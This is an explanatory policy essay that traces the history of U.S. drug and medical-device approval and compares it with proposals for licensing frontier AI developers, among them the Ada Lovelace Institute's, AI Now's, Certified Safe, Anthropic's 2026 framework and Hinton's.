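# Should Frontier AI Developers Be Licensed as Drug Makers Are?

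## What does drug regulation require, and why compare AI with it?

In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, has approved it. The company runs the tests and submits the results to the FDA. A similar rule applies to makers of the riskiest medical devices, such as implants. Researchers and campaigners have asked whether companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models should also need approval before releasing them.

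Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Frontier developers are the companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The question covers three duties, and a government could adopt any one without the others. A developer might have to test a model before releasing it. It might have to report the results to an authority or to the public. It might also have to provide public access, which means offering the model widely, on fair terms or at an affordable price. Drug law is a precedent for the first two duties but a poor one for the third, because the FDA does not set the prices of the drugs it approves.

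### From policing to permission

Federal drug law did not originally require manufacturers to seek approval or submit anything to the government before selling a product. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded medicines, but officials had to prove that a label was false and misleading before they could take a drug off the market, according to *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006). After officials seized a worthless cancer remedy in 1910, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress banned false therapeutic claims meant to defraud in 1912, but officials then had to prove what the seller knew. When they prosecuted the seller of Banbar, a weed extract for diabetes, they showed the jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury sided with the seller.

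The law changed after a mass poisoning. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that patients had safely taken as tablets and powder. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts how the company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and Massengill sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats. A few simple animal tests or a look at the medical journals would have exposed the danger, but the law required neither. The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. It had the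 power to seize the drug only because "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and this one contained no alcohol; the company would have broken no law if it had called the product a "solution".

After five years stuck in Congress, a bill to replace the 1906 Act passed in June 1938 as the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. For the first time, a manufacturer had to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The FDA could block an application, but, as Meadows explains, the application was approved automatically if the FDA did not act within a set period. *Part II*, an official FDA history, therefore overstates the requirement when it describes it as pre-market approval.

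Thalidomide, which a German firm had marketed as a sleeping pill, tested that arrangement when the American application reached Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, in 1960. According to Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Kelsey judged the evidence of safety inadequate and refused to let the application through, despite dozens of visits from the American licensee. Elsewhere the drug caused severe physical defects in an estimated 10,000 or more children. The 1938 Act worked in this case, but only because one official objected in time and kept objecting.

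Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which reversed the default by barring the sale of any new drug until the FDA had approved it. Firms also had to prove that a drug worked, with "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies, and to report adverse events. Proposals for AI can differ in the same way as the 1938 and 1962 drug laws. A law that lets a developer file its test results and release the model unless an official objects by a certain date is much less restrictive than one that makes the developer wait for approval, even if both require the same tests.

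### One drug, from animals to pharmacy

A company with a promising compound first tests it on animals to find out whether it is toxic and at what dose. It then applies to the FDA for permission to test the drug in people. The application contains the animal data, manufacturing information, any earlier human data and the plan for each trial, and the FDA has 30 days to review it. The agency can delay or stop the trial with a "clinical hold", for instance because volunteers would face unreasonable risk, although the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, describes such holds as rare. An institutional review board, a panel of scientists and lay people at a hospital or research institution, must also review the study.

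This is the first approval gate, a point that a firm may not pass without the regulator's consent. It comes years before any sale. The drug then goes through three phases of human trials. The figures below are the FDA's.

| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers look for | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
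| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Early signs of effect, more safety data | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, rarer or slower side effects | About 25–30% |

Multiplied together, these rates imply that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get past Phase 3.

Phase 3 trials provide most of the evidence about whether a drug works. Patients often recover or feel better for reasons unrelated to the drug, so researchers compare patients who take it with a control group who take a placebo or another treatment. They usually assign people to the groups at random and, where possible, keep patients and doctors from knowing who is in which group. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely cause.

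Two large controlled trials were traditionally enough, according to the FDA's guide to clinical research. In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced that the default would now be one, backed by "confirmatory evidence". Former top officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy, according to Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026). The FDA followed with draft guidance in June, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Confirmatory evidence can include trials of similar drugs, or records of how a disease progresses when untreated. By convention, a trial succeeds if an ineffective drug would produce a result at least that good less than 2.5% of the time. Under the draft, the threshold may need to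 be stricter for a drug that seemed unlikely to work before the trial, and may be looser for a drug with strong support from other evidence, according to a law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

The draft is not binding and does not change the statute, which already allowed the FDA to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. The agency's practice had changed well before the announcement. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed every novel drug the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 on, approvals most often rested on one study. An AI licensing law modeled on drug regulation would settle who decides, but it may leave the amount of proof largely to the regulator, which could raise or lower it later.

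After completing its trials, the company submits a new drug application, which must contain reports on all studies, data and analyses, from the animal work to Phase 3, along with a proposed label. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is fit for review. Physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and other specialists then each examine their own part, and the agency has 6 to 10 months to reach a decision, according to the FDA's *Step 4*, a guide to drug review. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented, manipulated or withheld data, and they also visit the factory. If doubts remain, the FDA may convene a committee of outside experts, with a patient representative and time for public comment. The agency then either approves the drug or sends a letter explaining why it will not yet do so. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that fund additional reviewers, in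 return for targets on how quickly the FDA reviews applications.

All drugs have adverse effects, so the FDA bases approval on whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use, under the conditions on the label. The label tells doctors what the drug is for, how to use it, and what claim the company has proved. For serious diseases, the agency can also grant accelerated approval based on an early sign such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the company later verifies that patients actually benefit.

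A manufacturer's duties continue after a drug goes on sale, under what is called post-market surveillance, because even 3,000 patients are too few to reveal every side effect. According to a Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, the manufacturer must investigate and report adverse events and periodically send the FDA any new information that might change its conclusions. If the agency finds that a drug is not safe or effective under the conditions on its label, it must withdraw approval. Withdrawal is rare, and Meadows writes that the FDA usually adds the new risk to the label and warns the public.

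### Devices: three classes and a shortcut

Until 1976, federal law largely left the states to supervise new medical devices, as the U.S. Supreme Court (2008) noted in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. Congress gave the FDA power to review devices before sale that year, after complex devices had multiplied and some had failed, most notoriously the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive implant. The law sorts devices by risk because they range from elastic bandages to heart valves.

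Class I devices pose minimal potential for harm, and their makers follow only general rules, such as those on labelling, manufacturing quality and the reporting of injuries. Class II devices are riskier and may have to meet additional requirements, such as performance standards. Class III devices sustain life, sit inside the body or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. They need full pre-market approval, for which the maker must supply scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness. The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for this approval. Only 9% of devices fall into Class III, compared with 53% in Class II and 35% in Class I, according to Piermatteo's FDA training slides, *How is My Medical Device Classified?*. A small change in design can move a product into a higher class. An electronic stethoscope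 is in Class II and needs review before sale, unlike a manual one, which is in Class I.

Most Class II devices reach the market through a shortcut called 510(k) notification. The maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, in its intended use, its technology and, where needed, its performance in tests. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court described this route as "focused on equivalence, not safety" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2008). The shortcut spares firms from proving the same thing repeatedly, but it also means that a device can reach the market through a long series of such comparisons without any device in the series having had a full review. A new device of low or moderate risk with no equivalent on the market can instead use the De Novo route, in which the FDA classifies it afresh.

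An AI regulator would soon face the same problem, because developers release new versions of their models every few months. If every version needed a full review, a model could be out of date before its review was finished. Requiring only that each version resemble the last could let small changes add up to a very different model that nobody had examined as a whole.

### Licence, registration, disclosure, liability

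People who want to regulate AI "like drugs" may have any of four legal tools in mind, and FDA regulation includes all four.

A licence is government permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. Approval of a new drug is a licence because the manufacturer may not market the drug without it, as the Department of Justice explained in *Wyeth v. Levine*, a case about drug labels. Legal scholars use a related term, "approval regulation", for a regime that requires a firm to test its product and lets a regulator use the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step.

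Through registration, the government only learns who is doing what. Device makers must register their facilities and list their products, but the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* warns that neither step means the agency has approved the firm or its products. A rule requiring AI developers to notify an authority of large training runs would also be a form of registration, unless it let the authority stop the runs.

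Disclosure rules require a firm to hand over or publish information, such as adverse event reports. A law can require disclosure alone, in which case the regulator learns about a danger but gains no right to block the product, though publicity or a court may still limit its sale.

Liability makes a firm pay after harm has occurred, and a licence does not necessarily remove it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a patient who had lost a forearm to gangrene after an injected anti-nausea drug entered an artery sued the manufacturer for failing to give an adequate warning. The manufacturer replied that the FDA had approved the label, but the justices upheld the patient's victory by six votes to three. A year earlier, in *Riegel*, they had ruled the other way on medical devices with full pre-market approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains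 that an express clause in the 1976 statute makes manufacturers of these devices immune from certain suits under state law. Lawyers call this displacement of state law by federal law pre-emption. Whoever drafts a licence for AI will have to choose between the two results, and developers have an obvious reason to prefer the second.

### What a frontier model is, and why anyone makes the comparison

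A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train it on huge quantities of text, computer code and often images. The network predicts the next fragment of a text, and software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure the amount of training in arithmetic operations (FLOP), so regulation can use a compute threshold, a rule that covers a model once its training has used more than a set number of operations.

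The result can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, on ratings from people or other models, and on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. After this training, the model can follow instructions, operate other software and decline some dangerous requests. Because these abilities come from training rather than from code written line by line, the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do.

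Developers test a model before release, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. Staff give the model sets of questions and long practical tasks, including hazardous ones such as finding flaws in software, and specialists write prompts to try to get around its safeguards. Sometimes an outside organisation, called an independent evaluator, also tests the model. By then the developer may already be using the model for its own work, which is called internal deployment, so some of the risk can arise before there is a product to approve.

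Developers release models in two main ways. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, which allows it to watch for misuse, restrict the model or switch it off. Or it can publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which nobody can reliably recall. The FDA's inspectors had an easier task in 1937 because they were looking for physical bottles. Models also change after release in ways that pills do not. The developer may retrain a model, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools, and other companies build their own products on it.

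*Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, makes the fullest case for comparing AI with drugs despite these differences. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, and covers foundation models, a broad category of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. The institute concludes that they are at least as complex as Class III devices and more novel, with risks potentially as severe. It wants AI law to borrow approval gates, a burden of proof on the developer, wide access to information for the regulator, and scrutiny that rises with risk and novelty. Javorsky, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, adds that competition gives every company a reason to skip slow, expensive safety tests unless the law binds all of them, because a company that pays for the tests falls behind rivals that don't.

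The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, instead values the FDA for producing knowledge. Requiring firms to run and document studies created a new field of expertise about medicines. The institute also points out that the FDA considers benefits as well as dangers, whereas AI policy has looked mostly at dangers. It concedes that assessing benefits in this way is hard to apply to AI. A trial can check a drug maker's claim that a compound treats a named disease, but makers of general-purpose models seldom claim anything so specific.

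These arguments support studying the FDA, but they don't prove that its methods would work on software. The Ada Lovelace Institute based its judgement about severity on expert opinion, and it acknowledges that the exact risks are not fully clear. It also warns that compliance could cost enough to favour large incumbents, and that a regulator might come to depend on the industry for expertise. In the 1937 sulfanilamide case, the toxicity test already existed and Massengill only had to run it. For foundation models, by contrast, the institute found risk modelling "poor or non-existent" in 2023, so a regulator that copied the 1938 Act for AI would have had to help invent the tests it required.

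## What exactly have advocates proposed?

Advocates have called for "an FDA for AI" for about ten years without agreeing on what it would do. Some want a regulator to approve each model before release, and others want approval before training starts. Anthropic's detailed proposal of June 2026 would let companies release models without prior approval and give the government power to intervene if certain things went wrong.

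### Early calls, 2016 to 2023

The lawyer Andrew Tutt named the idea in *An FDA for Algorithms*, an article he circulated in 2016 and published in the *Administrative Law Review* in 2017. He was writing about machine-learning programs, such as those that steer self-driving cars, whose behavior their makers could not always predict or explain. He expected lawsuits and criminal law to be poor ways of dealing with them. He wanted a federal agency to sort algorithms into classes by complexity and potential for harm, much as the FDA sorts medical devices, and to keep the riskiest off the market until their makers had proved them safe and effective in trials. The agency could also require disclosure and restrict how people used an algorithm.

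Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety rules. He also proposed that models pass specific tests before release and that outside experts audit them. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release, and for an agency that could recall a product afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men and argued that the law should regulate risky uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

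In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, a group of academics and policy researchers that included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the release or even the training of frontier models. They thought licences suited only the most dangerous work and might be too heavy a burden on the models of 2023. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, went further with an outline for a law that would have made developers of models such as GPT-4 obtain a licence from an independent body. Licensed developers would have had to test models before release, manage the risks and report incidents. Congress did not enact the proposal.

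Many of these past proposals included little detail about procedure. The senators' outline would have required companies to have a testing programme, but did not specify which tests to run, when to run them or what result would be good enough.

### One gate or two?

The Ada Lovelace Institute filled in some of that procedure in December 2023. It proposed requiring approval for the foundation model itself, because many other companies build on a single model and a fault in it can spread to all their products. The developer would carry the burden of proof. Outside auditors would have to examine the model as part of the approval process, and the regulator could also consider a "sandbox", a supervised trial in real-world conditions.

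The institute wanted finished applications in critical or high-risk areas to need a further approval. A company that built a medical adviser on an approved model, for instance, would still need permission from whichever agency already supervised medicine. Patients receive a drug in the form tested in trials, whereas a general-purpose model can be built into products for hospitals, banks or schools, and its developer may not know about them. A hospital regulator would therefore learn little about the adviser from the model's approval.

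Developers would also have to notify the regulator before large training runs, document their training data, and list the changes they planned or could foresee making to a model. After release, they would have to report incidents and near misses. Websites that host models for download, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, would have to take down harmful ones. This rule would apply to open-weight models that a developer's own promises could not cover, but it would not remove copies already on people's computers.

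The institute wanted the new regulator to have funding at least comparable to that of regulators for nuclear power, aviation and medicines, and gave two British examples. The Civil Aviation Authority had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation had about £90 million and 700 staff. Developers above a certain size would fund part of this through compulsory fees, and smaller companies might face lighter requirements.

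Experts convened by the AI Now Institute doubted that FDA-style approval would work for base models. The group included former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists. *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, an early 2024 memo summarizing the group's main points, calls "an FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor". The FDA's methods carry over best to applications, which can be tested for whether they do a stated job safely. To test a base model the same way, a regulator would have to anticipate every harm it might cause in every use, which may be impossible. The group suggested drawing on financial regulation, which deals with dangers that spread through a whole system. It also said that developers should, at a minimum, document their base models and training data so that others can evaluate the applications.

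The two institutes also differ over fees. The Ada Lovelace Institute saw compulsory payments as a way to keep a regulator independent. The AI Now group pointed out that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay its fees. The fees fund reviewers' salaries, but they also give the industry some leverage over the agency. A general levy on AI companies that gave them no right to review the budget might avoid this.

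### Making firms produce information

The AI Now group was more interested in the knowledge that the FDA makes companies produce. Before the agency existed, the memo argues, the drug industry was about as opaque as the AI industry is now. Today the FDA turns much of what companies submit into information the public can use. An AI law on this model would require a developer to explain how a system works, what problem it addresses, what benefit it brings and where it fails.

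The memo notes that machine-learning researchers have often failed to reproduce one another's published findings, so some companies may have no reliable way to prove the benefits they advertise. The group did not want regulators to count profit or growth as the main benefit. It distinguished the "users" of a system, often the organisations that buy it, from the people on whom they use it. An employer that buys software to screen job applicants may save money while the software's errors harm the applicants, and regulators would miss that harm if they measured only the benefit to the employer.

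The group thought record-keeping alone would improve on the present situation, because it would force companies to examine their own practices and give enforcement agencies documents to use later. But the drug industry's records exist because the FDA controls entry to the market. According to the memo, companies have the strongest reason to comply just before a product goes on sale, and the agency's influence drops sharply afterward. Getting the information without licensing would therefore require another source of pressure. The group proposed penalties far above current levels, large enough to trouble some of the world's biggest companies.

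If the FDA approves a drug that it should not have, doctors can decline to prescribe it and insurers can refuse to pay for it. The group thought that AI lacked a comparable second check. It did not agree on every point, and its memo is more a set of observations for legislators than a plan they could enact.

### Permission to train

*Safe before sale* would have a developer notify the regulator before a large training run, while *Certified Safe* (2024) would also make the developer wait for the regulator's answer before starting. Like a study by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell from the same year, *Certified Safe* is about approval regulation, but it takes most of its procedure from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies the design of each new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it.

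A company planning to train a model with more computation than some large threshold would first apply for a "Training Authorization". In its application, the company would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's capabilities would grow during training, and let the regulator verify that agreed safety and security measures were in place. Training could not begin until the regulator consented.

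While the model trained under supervision, the regulator and the company would draw up two documents. One, the "Certification Basis", would list the requirements the model had to meet before the company could legally release it. The other would describe an experiment to test each requirement. For example, if the model must not help a beginner make a dangerous virus, the experiment might compare how far beginners got on harmless stand-in tasks with and without the model. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would verify the results against the list. A model that met every requirement would receive a deployment card stating the conditions of legal release, along with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

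Starting this early matters because thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, and a company can use it internally without ever offering it for sale. A rule that applied only at release would miss both. Officials could also compare the early estimates of capability with the model's actual abilities at checkpoints during training. If the model repeatedly exceeded the company's forecasts, they would know that the company could not predict what it was building.

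The closest thing in drug law to permission to train a model is the FDA's review before a company first gives a compound to volunteers. By then the company has animal data, whereas an AI developer applying to train a model would have only plans and forecasts, perhaps supported by tests of earlier or smaller models.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges several obstacles. Nobody has yet written a complete list of requirements that would guarantee a model is ready for release, and there is no reliable experiment for checking many of the plausible ones. Companies might use models internally without permission, a compute threshold might cover harmless models, and the paperwork might slow American developers down. The report's most urgent recommendations are to improve evaluations, start specifying what readiness means, and get better at detecting large training runs, all of which would have to happen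 before a regulator could issue its first certificate.

It also relies rather heavily on the FAA's safety record, citing a count of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count predates the January 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67 people, and excludes the 346 people killed abroad in 2018 and 2019 in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

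### Anthropic's proposal

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked governments for transparency laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the form of the coming dangers was unclear, so a detailed law might well have targeted the wrong ones. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. If a company fixes its list of requirements too early, he warns, items that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort while serious risks go unlisted. A regulator drawing up a Certification Basis could make the same mistake, and its requirements would be legally binding.

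He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary with the same title as his essay, the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

Amodei mentions drugs alongside cars and airplanes as useful products that can kill many people if companies design them badly, but he bases his proposal mainly on aviation. He wants rules patterned on the FAA's, with technical testing and audits, and wants the government to block or reverse the release of models that fall short. He discusses the FDA chiefly as an agency that needs to speed up. He says a drug candidate usually takes seven to eight years to get through regulation, and he fears that AI will produce more candidates than the system can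 handle. He suggests that regulators prepare to accept AI predictions instead of some animal tests, and simulated control groups instead of some trial participants.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published at the same time, gives the details. The rules would apply to developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Universities and most start-ups would be exempt, but so would a company with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget, however dangerous its model. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later.

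Covered developers would test for four risks:

- help with biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could speed up or worsen the other three

Developers would publish summaries of the results and report serious incidents to a government agency. These duties do not cover many of the harms that concerned the Ada Lovelace Institute, such as discrimination, misinformation and poor labour practices. Anthropic would let states legislate on matters outside the federal safety rules.

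Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and could expect reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish its own view of whether the company had judged the risks correctly. Because developers would choose their own evaluators, Anthropic foresees that they may shop around for a lenient one. It suggests that the government could instead rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

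### What the power to block amounts to

Anthropic wants the government to be able to "block or deter" dangerous releases, and its summary describes this as going beyond both current law and the bills then in Congress. The framework offers a menu of options instead of a single mechanism. An agency would read the published reports and look for any of four violations:

- The developer failed to complete or publish a required document or review.
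- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the outcome.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found that a model, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer had corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

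The framework also lists ways to restrain the agency. Legislators could make it go to court for every remedy, with a fast track or temporary orders in emergencies. They could let it act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. They could require it to treat equally capable models alike, and give developers a quick appeal to a judge. Legislators could combine any of these restraints with any of the remedies.

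This is much weaker than the aviation comparison suggests. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA approves it. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer needs no consent before release, whereas even the American drug law of 1938 made companies file an application and wait. The developer must publish a system card, a document describing the model's tests and capabilities, when it releases a substantially more capable model. But the evaluator's published review covers the latest risk report, which the company must produce only every six months. A new model could therefore reach the public before any outsider had published an opinion on it.

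If legislators also limited the agency to acting on the listed violations, it could do nothing about a danger that both the company and its evaluator had missed, even if the agency's own scientists had spotted it. Anthropic accepts this kind of limit to prevent arbitrary decisions. Whether that is reasonable depends on how good the evaluators are, and Anthropic itself says that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. It suggests that governments could start with a lighter version and tighten it as the field develops.

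Anthropic asks for less protection from liability than makers of the riskiest medical devices have. It proposes that complying with federal AI rules should give a developer neither immunity nor a presumption in its favour, and that Congress should override state safety laws only if it passes a federal law at least as strong as the framework.

The company's position has since changed. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow development so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). In November, he proposed further principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on choices such as whether developers are willing or required to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

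### Hinton's version

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Hinton said that convincing the FDA takes something like a billion dollars' worth of work, and he thought AI companies should face at least that much. The Chinese technology site IT之家 also reported his guess that only a year or two remained before things became much worse (2026, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*).

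Hinton had just attended a closed briefing for American senators where the drug comparison came up, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the interview. He left slightly more hopeful, though he noted that the senators who attended were those already worried about AI. He did not want to stop development, and said good regulation was more like a steering wheel than a brake. He rejected the suggestion that AI systems could do the regulating. He thought they might help test one another, but that people should decide which risks to accept.

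White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett has also used the comparison. Hinton specifies only who should bear the burden of proof. His billion dollars is a rough measure of effort; taken literally, it would equal a year's research budget for a company at Anthropic's spending threshold.

### The proposals side by side

| | Ada Lovelace Institute | *Certified Safe* | AI Now Institute | Anthropic | Hinton |
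|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of foundation models and makers of high-risk applications | Developers planning a training run above a large compute threshold | Companies throughout the supply chain, especially makers of applications | Developers above 10^25 FLOP that also earn over $500m from AI or spend over $1bn on AI R&D | AI companies, with no threshold |
| Where the gates stand | Before a model's release, and again before high-risk uses | Before training and before release | Before an application's sale; doubtful for base models | No gate; violations can lead to a ban | Before release |
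| Who tests | Developers and outside auditors | Developers, with the regulator verifying | Developers, with duties to document | Developers and at least one independent evaluator | Developers |
| What they must show | Safety | Every item on a list written for that model | Safety and benefits | How they handle four catastrophic risks | Safety |
| Who can refuse | A regulator, plus existing agencies for applications | The regulator, at each gate | A regulator that controls market entry | An agency or a court, after a violation | A regulator |
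| Access | For evaluators and civil society only | No | No | No general duty | No |

No one in the table proposes requiring developers to offer their models to the public at a fair price. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants access for people who would scrutinise the models, and it counts wide public availability among the features that could increase harm. Amodei comes closest to proposing a public right of access, suggesting that anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government should have AI at least as capable as the government's own. He also hopes democracies will help bring AI's benefits to developing countries, and in its framework Anthropic asks governments to help developers release cyber tools safely to large numbers of defenders. None of these proposals would require a company to serve a customer it wanted to turn away.

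### Who would gain

The proposers have interests of their own. The Ada Lovelace Institute is a civil society organisation that wants civil society to have access to models. The AI Now Institute wants penalties that would hurt the large technology companies it criticises. *Certified Safe* recommends more research on evaluations, which would create work for evaluation researchers. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has no product to protect, but Huxiu mentions that he has a forthcoming book about superhuman AI.

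Anthropic has far more money at stake. It already publishes the kind of safety documents it wants the law to require, so a rival that had never written any would have more catching up to do. Anthropic also keeps its models on its own servers, so it could obey an order to restrict a model already in use more easily than the developer of an open-weight model could. And it has good reason to want the limits on the agency's discretion, including a rule against political favouritism, because, as Quartz reported, the Trump administration had put it on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

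Other parts of the framework would cost Anthropic a good deal, because the rules would cover the company, fines would rise with its worldwide revenue, and it would remain open to lawsuits. A developer would ask for rules that bind its competitors whether it sincerely wanted to spend more on safety or wanted to hold them back, so legislators can't tell its motive from the request alone. They can check whether each clause would burden the proposer as heavily as its rivals. By that test, the liability clause looks better than the reliance on evaluators whom developers choose.

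They can also watch how companies respond when a general principle becomes a specific rule. Hinton praised Amodei for admitting that a company's interests can conflict with safety, and said large AI companies tend to support reasonable regulation until someone drafts it. Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in May 2023, but two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

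## Does the drug model fit frontier AI, or would another fit better?

An approval law needs a definite product, a firm that answers for it and some way to tell whether it is dangerous. Drug regulators usually have all three. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined what makes the FDA's system possible and how much of that exists in AI. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell was at Harvard College. They take no position on whether the FDA's system is good for medicine.

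### Why testing and the veto reinforce each other

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a combination of two powers, the power to require tests and the power to veto a product based on the results. Either power can exist alone. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of very large models to send the government certain test results but gave officials no power to block a release. Conversely, many licences depend on a fee or a form and require no testing.

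The veto gives the regulator control over the tests. A drug company runs its trials the way the FDA wants because it needs the results to get approval. Companies also test more than they otherwise would, since the regulator usually wants stronger evidence before a launch than the company does. Most of the system's cost comes from those experiments, not from the approval decision. Carpenter (2024) adds in an earlier draft of the argument, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that the value of this extra testing depends partly on how useful the information is to everyone else.

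New medicines earn more than old ones, partly because patents expire, so drug companies also have to keep applying for new approvals. Even a rich company needs a good reputation with the regulator, which can improve its odds of approval and shorten the wait. AI developers would probably feel this pressure more strongly, because they replace their best models every few months and a short delay could make them lose their lead. The same pressure would give an unfair regulator power over them, which helps explain why Anthropic wants to limit officials' discretion.

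### Is there a fixed product to approve?

The FDA regulates the drug itself even more than the company that makes it. A chemist can check whether a tablet contains the approved compound, and next year's tablets will contain the same compound.

Suppose a developer wins approval for a model in January. In February it fine-tunes the model, changing its weights by training it further on new examples. In March it leaves the weights alone but connects the model to a web browser, a customer's email and a program that lets it work unattended for hours. Carpenter and Ezell warn that both kinds of change can alter a model's risk, and that companies further down the supply chain can make them too. The law also has to specify whether a model counts as new if it is trained separately but has nearly the same design and data as an approved one.

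A poorly defined product is harder to monitor after release, as well as harder to approve. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule or received the same hip implant. But a report of harm from a model with one company's fine-tuning and tools may reveal little about how the same model behaves elsewhere.

The FDA has a partial answer for medical devices that contain AI. Since December 2022, the law has let a device maker include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. Under the FDA's guidance, finalised for AI devices in December 2024, the maker should list the specific changes it intends to make and assess their benefits and risks, separately and together. It should also explain how it will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results the change must achieve. If the FDA authorises the device with its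 plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. For example, a company whose software looks for tumours on scans could retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, as long as its accuracy stayed above the agreed level.

Frontier developers could use such a plan for routine updates. A regulator might let a developer speed up a model or rewrite its standing instructions, provided the developer reran the hazard tests and the scores stayed within agreed limits. The plan would be much less useful for a new generation of models. A device keeps one intended use, and its maker can say beforehand what an update should achieve, but developers train larger models partly to gain abilities they cannot list in advance.

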